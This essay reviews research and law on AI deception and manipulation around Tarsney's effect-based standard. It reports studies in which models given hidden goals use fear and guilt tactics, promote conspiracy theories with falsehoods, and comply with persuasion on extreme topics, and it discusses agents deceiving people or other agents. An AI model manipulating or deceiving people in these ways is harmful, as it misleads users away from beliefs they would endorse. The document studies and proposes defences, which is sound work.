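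Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two nutritional supplements. The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version with the same kind of goal but instructed not to deceive. Instead of talking to an AI, a comparison group read cards that favoured one option.

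In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative tactics when its instructions called for them, and 8.8% when they did not. The extra tactics often did not make the model more influential. Both versions influenced people's views on policy more than the cards did, but neither was significantly more effective than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. The model had the most influence on financial decisions and the least on health.

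These results support Tarsney's decision to judge statements by their effects, since counting tactics would have been a poor guide to influence. But Akbulut and colleagues counted any movement towards the model's goal, including movement that people might endorse on reflection. The funds and supplements were fictional, and almost all the specific information about them was on the cards. For these topics, the researchers could quite easily have checked what people would endorse by asking some participants to read the cards for both sides and take their time to decide.

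Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, also found that tactics are a poor guide to effects. They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. In their study, PUPPET, 1,035 people each talked with GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as to encourage unnecessary spending, and in others it had a "prosocial" one, such as to point out cheaper options. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

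Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the transcripts. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was weak (0.14). LLMs did better when asked to predict the change in belief directly, with correlations of about 0.4.

Predicting a change in someone's belief is still different from predicting whether they have been misled. A shift of 20 points might move them closer to the view they would endorse or further from it. PUPPET relies on the researchers' own judgement to separate good influence from bad, an approach Tarsney wanted to avoid. For example, it treats encouraging rest as prosocial, but some people might decide after careful thought that they ought to work more.

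The research organisation FAR.AI uses simulated listeners to test whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) count as an attempt any content that appears intended to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. One LLM talks to a second, which plays a sceptical human, and a third judges whether the first tried to persuade the second. The test covers 600 topics, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and joining a terrorist group.

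Many models were often willing to argue for harmful things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. GPT and Claude almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

This kind of test is automatic, so evaluators could run it on many fine-tuned variants without exposing anyone to dangerous arguments. But it measures willingness to persuade, which is harmful only on some topics. An attempt to persuade someone to stop smoking would also count.

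### The claimed advantage of truth

Tarsney hopes that defensive systems can protect people even from more capable AI systems. One of his grounds is that it is generally easier to lead people towards the beliefs and choices they would endorse than away from them. He gives two reasons:

- **Misleading people means working against their natural tendencies.** If someone would accept a claim after seeing the evidence and thinking about it, an honest speaker can simply give her the evidence and some time. A dishonest speaker needs a more complicated strategy, which may depend on her not seeing certain information.
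- **Lies have to be kept consistent.** It is often hard to mislead without saying or implying something false, and each new falsehood has to fit with what the speaker said before. This would be especially difficult for an AI system that doesn't remember all its past conversations. True statements never contradict each other.

He also points to everyday evidence. Most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and people make far more money by selling genuine goods and services than by running scams. Science progresses because researchers usually gain more from real discoveries than from fraud. In his view, a less intelligent scientist with a real discovery has much better prospects than a cleverer rival relying on deception. Great intelligence also doesn't make someone irresistibly persuasive. Plato never persuaded Syracuse to adopt the ideal state he described in the *Republic*, and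 Einstein failed to persuade governments to give up nuclear weapons.

The examples of scams and science come from settings where customers complain, police investigate, and other laboratories repeat experiments. These examples suggest that truth does well when people have the time and means to check, but they are weaker evidence about a single conversation. The example of Einstein could even count against Tarsney. If people would endorse abolishing nuclear weapons after careful thought, then Einstein failed to lead them towards that view despite his brilliance.

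### When the same AI argues for both sides

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an LLM can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether LLMs can also increase such belief. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an LLM randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

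The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' instructions allowed them to lie, except in the third row.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
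| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models could lie, the side arguing against the conspiracy had no consistent advantage. This is a serious problem for Tarsney's claim, at least for average beliefs after one conversation. GPT-5.2 was an exception, but only because it usually didn't follow instructions to argue for the conspiracy. It did so in just 21.4% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points on average. This result shows how a developer can train a model and isn't evidence that people resist falsehoods.

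The experiments test the claim only indirectly, because Costello and colleagues did not measure what participants would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. But their automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, and most people would probably become more sceptical of a false theory after studying the evidence. One difference that favours Tarsney doesn't appear in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

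Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments hardly affected its ability to argue against conspiracies but made it much less able to promote them. This was partly because it sometimes failed to argue for the theory at all, but even when it did argue for it, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. This supports Tarsney's view that misleading people is harder without falsehoods. But the difficulty is limited, since the model still increased belief in conspiracies by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context.

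### Do falsehoods help?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that falsehoods are what make an AI system persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 LLMs, most of which had instructions to persuade them about a political issue. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

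The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Asking them for facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply asking them to persuade, but it also made some of them less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

False claims did not seem to add to persuasion. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and it did not become significantly more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

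False claims therefore neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt persuasion. A model that is careless with the truth can make more claims, because people can't easily check a long series of them during a conversation. The study can't show whether people moved towards views they would endorse, since the issues were matters of political opinion and the models argued for positions on both the left and the right.

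Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for Tarsney's point about intelligence, if the computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to its ability. They estimated that ten times more computing power would add only 1.6 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because of their later training. But if later training matters that much, someone without the largest models could build a very persuasive system. A small model with special training was about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

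### What happens after the conversation

Truth did better once people heard a correction. In the first conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants whom the AI had misled that it had done so, then had its false claims rebutted in a second conversation. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This fits Tarsney's idea that information leads people back towards the views they would endorse. But the conditions favoured the correction, because participants knew that the first AI had deceived them and it had no chance to reply.

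People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but did not rise significantly with any of the four models after the AI argued for it. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that misleading people may be easier than getting them to act on what they've been told.

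None of these experiments tests Tarsney's point about keeping lies consistent, because each deceptive AI had only one conversation in which it could contradict itself. A test would need the same people to talk to the same system over weeks or months. But a deceiver might not need that long. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's political opinions remained a month later, without any further conversation. Tarsney grants that the advantage of truth is not absolute, and that a dangerous AI system might have to deceive people successfully only once or twice.

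## What would the standard require of regulators and developers?

Testing every AI model on people would cost too much, so Tarsney wants other AI systems to do much of the checking. He calls these defensive systems and would train them to detect misleading output or counteract it by adding context. He also proposes "extreme transparency", rules that would require people to disclose how they produced AI-generated content. Both proposals would bring people closer to semi-ideal conditions by giving them more information, without banning misleading statements.

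### How defensive systems would work

A defensive system would respond to single statements. For example, if an AI system had written the car advertisement, the defensive system might add a note about the competitor's award. It would also look for patterns, so if a model, company or political campaign regularly misled people, the system could flag its content as untrustworthy. Such flags would help against a stream of AI-written crime reports about one group, where each report may be accurate but the selection is misleading.

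In 2024, Tarsney thought LLMs were already fairly well suited to this work because they know a lot and understand ambiguity and implication. He cites William Saunders and colleagues, who found in 2022 that LLMs could point out flaws in summaries of longer texts, including summaries people wrote to mislead.

To train such a system, researchers would first find out what people conclude after sustained inquiry. They would then reward the system for notes that move other people's beliefs and choices towards those conclusions. This would be expensive, but Tarsney thinks it might be feasible because developers would need to do it only once per generation of AI. Alternatively, human evaluators could score the system's notes for helpfulness after investigating a statement themselves.

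The second method looks safer because evaluators who had studied the question could mark down a bad argument. A system rewarded only for the views people end up with could learn to use faulty arguments, a risk that DeliberationBench also identifies in training models to match its polls.

Under the definition, whether a statement is deceptive depends on the addressee, and neither method solves the problem this creates for a public note with many readers. A note about the savings from heat pumps might bring a sceptical homeowner closer to the credence she would endorse and push her enthusiastic neighbour further from his. Notes written for each reader would avoid this, but the annotator would need to know a great deal about everyone it advised, and that knowledge would also make it a powerful tool for manipulation.

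Tarsney considers three ways of running defensive systems:

- Governments could require them by law. National or international regulators would maintain them, perhaps with money from a tax on the companies whose AI they check.
- AI companies could agree on an industry standard and attach assessments from reputable organisations to their models' output.
- Non-profits could offer them to the public, for instance as browser plug-ins.

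The plug-in is the least intrusive choice, but it would mostly reach people who are already suspicious enough to install it. It also wouldn't work on text messages on a phone.

### Is hallucination the easier problem?

Tarsney's plan depends on solving hallucination, because a defensive system that invents facts would be worse than useless. He expects hallucination to be much easier to solve than deception. He sees hallucination as a problem of capability, which should shrink as AI improves, and deception as a problem of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), which gets more serious as AI improves.

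Recent figures don't fit this neatly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model that doesn't answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) adds 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

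The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of what the model writes is false. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answers 58 of every 100 questions correctly. Its rate of 11% applies to the other 42, so it answers about 5 questions in 100 wrongly. The questions are also harder than those in everyday use. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the ones that had become too easy, so older rates are not comparable with these.

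The trend within each company's models is a problem for Tarsney's premise. GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index of ability, but it guesses more often when it lacks the answer. Carbon scores nine points higher than Argon and also guesses more often in such cases. Carbon lacks the answer less often than Argon, but it still gives more wrong answers, about 5 in 100 compared with about 2.

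Whether a model admits ignorance seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it, which makes hallucination partly an alignment problem. Still, Argon's 4% is encouraging for Tarsney because it shows that a developer can build a capable model that rarely guesses. A defensive system could also look facts up, whereas this test measures what models can recall. But an annotator that never stated a falsehood could mislead by leaving something out.

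### Three disclosure rules and one campaign message

Defensive systems would work better with information about where a statement came from. Some laws, which Tarsney calls "bot or not" laws, already require people to disclose that content is AI-generated. He would add three requirements.

Suppose a campaign sends a retired woman this AI-generated text message: "Councillor Reed's plan scraps the number 14 bus to your clinic." The message is true, but a more frequent bus would replace the number 14.

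- **"Which bot?"** The campaign would have to name the exact model variant. A defensive system could then check whether that variant, perhaps one the campaign had fine-tuned itself, had a record of misleading voters.
- **"What prompt?"** The campaign would have to disclose its instructions to the model. These might read: "Find the part of Reed's plan that will worry each voter most."
- **"Original output"** The campaign would have to disclose everything the model wrote. Perhaps the model had added a sentence about the replacement bus and a member of staff deleted it.

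The rules support one another. A campaign that expected to have to disclose its prompts could train a model to be alarming by default and then give it an innocent prompt. Only the first rule would help to expose this. If developers update a model too often for it to build up a record, Tarsney suggests testing each variant before release and publishing the results, as regulators do for car safety.

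### Records, watermarks and open-weight models

The message could carry a code linking to all this information, but someone has to catch senders who leave the code out. One method is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text that identifies its source. Tarsney notes that durable watermarks had proved difficult even for 1,000-word essays. A message of a few sentences may be too short to hide a copy of a long prompt and the original output.

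He therefore prefers that AI companies store users' prompts and their models' replies, and compare suspicious messages with these records. If a company found that the campaign attacking Reed's plan had sent AI-generated messages without the code, it could warn the campaign and eventually cut off its access. Regulators would make sure companies took this seriously. A campaign could still try to avoid detection by rewording the messages.

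This arrangement works only while a few monitored companies control the dangerous models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no AI company keeps a record. Tarsney accepts that if dangerous models spread widely, even minimal disclosure rules will be much harder to enforce.

They have spread widely, with a short delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the best open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for the overall leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American model, Amazon's Ergo. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

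So a company's records can cover the best models for only about three or four months before an unrecorded model catches up. This delay may matter even less for persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training could make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one. Records would still identify careless senders and those who prefer a convenient commercial service, but they would be least useful against a determined propagandist.

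### The cost of disclosing prompts

Prompts often contain private information. A tenant who asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord may mention an illness she wants to keep out of the letter. If the "what prompt?" rule covered all AI-generated content, she would have to reveal the illness or write the letter without help. A campaign's prompt might contain personal data about the voter. Record-keeping adds to the risk because companies would have to store conversations they might otherwise delete.

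Letting others read prompts and drafts also harms free speech. People use drafts to try out opinions they would never publish, and may stop if others can read the drafts. Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. American courts have allowed laws that make political advertisers name their sponsors, but a prompt reveals much more than a sponsor's name.

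These drawbacks are a strong reason to limit the rule to organisations that send commercial or political messages on a large scale. Tarsney worries most about these senders, and they have a weaker claim to privacy than the tenant. A regulator could also let auditors read the prompts without publishing them, though voters would then have to trust the auditors.

### "Minimal paternalism" and the neutral annotator

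Tarsney calls his approach "minimal paternalism". He would answer misleading speech with more speech rather than ban all potentially misleading uses of AI in marketing or politics, and he would trust people who have heard both sides to respond reasonably, or at least not disastrously. The approach is still slightly paternalistic, since speakers could not send an AI-generated message without the note and listeners could not avoid seeing it. He thinks the speed of progress in AI may justify this.

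The notes would go on all AI-generated content. Tarsney worries about letting a government or technology company choose which statements deserve a critical note, because it could choose the ones it dislikes. If every statement gets a note, nobody has that power. But people may stop reading notes that appear on every recipe and work email.

An annotator that covers every message could still write damning notes on one party's messages and bland ones on the other's. Tarsney would accept a legal requirement only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral, for instance because the human feedback came from a random sample of the population. Random sampling would stop a developer from choosing evaluators who share its politics. But it would not protect a minority from the majority's prejudices, and someone would still have to choose the questions and write the evaluators'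 instructions.

Letting users judge the notes has a different weakness, because people may prefer notes that agree with them. The social network X partly solves this in its Community Notes programme by showing a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. An AI annotator could use the same test, though few notes on the most divisive questions might pass. Having several competing annotators would prevent any one from becoming an official voice, but each side might choose its own. No single institution can guarantee neutrality. The best available protection is probably to publish the training data and let outsiders, including the annotator's political opponents, test the notes.

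### What the law required in December 2026

None of the main laws on misleading AI uses Tarsney's standard, but several contain parts of it.

| Rule | In application since | What it depends on | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | objective or effect, plus significant harm | a ban on certain manipulative systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | use of AI | notices, hidden marks and some visible labels |
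| California's bot law (SB 1001) | 1 July 2019 | intent to mislead | disclosure that an account is a bot |
| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | 2 August 2026 | use of AI | hidden source data, optional visible labels, a detection tool |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | use of AI | visible and hidden labels, some records |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deception standard | 1983 policy statement | likely effect on consumers | no deceptive commercial practices |

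Article 5 of the AI Act is the closest of these to Tarsney's definition of manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the distortion leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator need not prove that anyone intended it, although lawyers may argue about the word "purposefully". The main difference from Tarsney's definition is the requirement of harm. The shopper who spends an extra £120 on the wrong printer has probably not suffered significant harm, so the article would probably not protect her.

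The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover systems intended to produce such material. They also cover systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Legislators could copy this approach for misleading output, since it holds developers responsible regardless of what they or their systems intended.

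Article 50 sets four disclosure duties, by the law firm DLA Piper's (2026) count, two for providers of AI systems and two for the organisations that use them. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must mark generated content in a machine-readable form. According to the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Organisations that use AI systems must label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

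The duty to label text doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under Tarsney's "original output" rule, human editing is instead a reason for disclosure. In the bus example, a staff member's edits made the message more misleading, so Tarsney would want voters to see what the model originally wrote.

California's bot law depends most clearly on intent. It prohibits using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that disclosed what it was could mislead voters about everything else without breaking this law. The state's AI Transparency Act does more to identify which bot produced the content, because it requires large providers to embed the AI system's name and version. But it covers only images, video and audio, so the campaign's text message would not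 have to include this information.

China's rules do cover text. Providers must put a visible label on content that could confuse the public, and must put hidden data identifying the provider in the file. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. This is a limited version of the record-keeping Tarsney prefers, and it doesn't make the prompt public.

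The FTC's standard is closest to Tarsney's definition of deception. A business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent, and a true statement can break the rule if it leaves out something important. But the FTC or a court decides what is misleading, while Tarsney would ask what the addressee herself would endorse. The FTC's standard also applies only to commerce, so it would not cover the message about the bus.

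CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't establish that either company deceived anyone.

### When the speaker is an AI agent

Tarsney also hopes that defensive systems can help against future AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and might deceive people for their own ends. He wrote in 2024 that LLMs "do not seem particularly agentic or goal-driven". They answered questions one at a time and did not plan for later rewards. He expected developers to build agents on top of them, but he also expected that some of the most advanced systems would be relatively safe, with no goals of their own, and could check what the agents told people. He thinks truth has an advantage over deception, so a checker could be useful even against a more capable agent,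 as one layer of protection among several.

Tarsney's picture of LLMs as non-agentic is now out of date. Companies sell their leading models as agents, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the two models for coding and computer use. A developer can still have such a model only comment on statements. But "non-agentic" then describes the model's job, and it is less clear that the model itself has no goals that could affect its comments. Tarsney's argument needs a checker that people have reason to trust, and they can no longer assume that an ordinary LLM is one.

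Agents also make his disclosure rules harder to apply. If an assistant sends an email after several days of work, its "prompt" may include the user's original request, hundreds of documents and messages from other agents. Disclosing all of this would expose far more private information than disclosing a single prompt, and few recipients could make sense of it.

His definitions also need some adjustment because they assume that the addressee is a person. Suppose a shop's AI agent misleads a customer's AI agent into ordering the wrong printer. The customer never reads the misleading statement, but she ends up with a printer she would not have chosen on reflection. The natural solution is to apply the test to the person whose choice the statement affects, whether or not she sees it.
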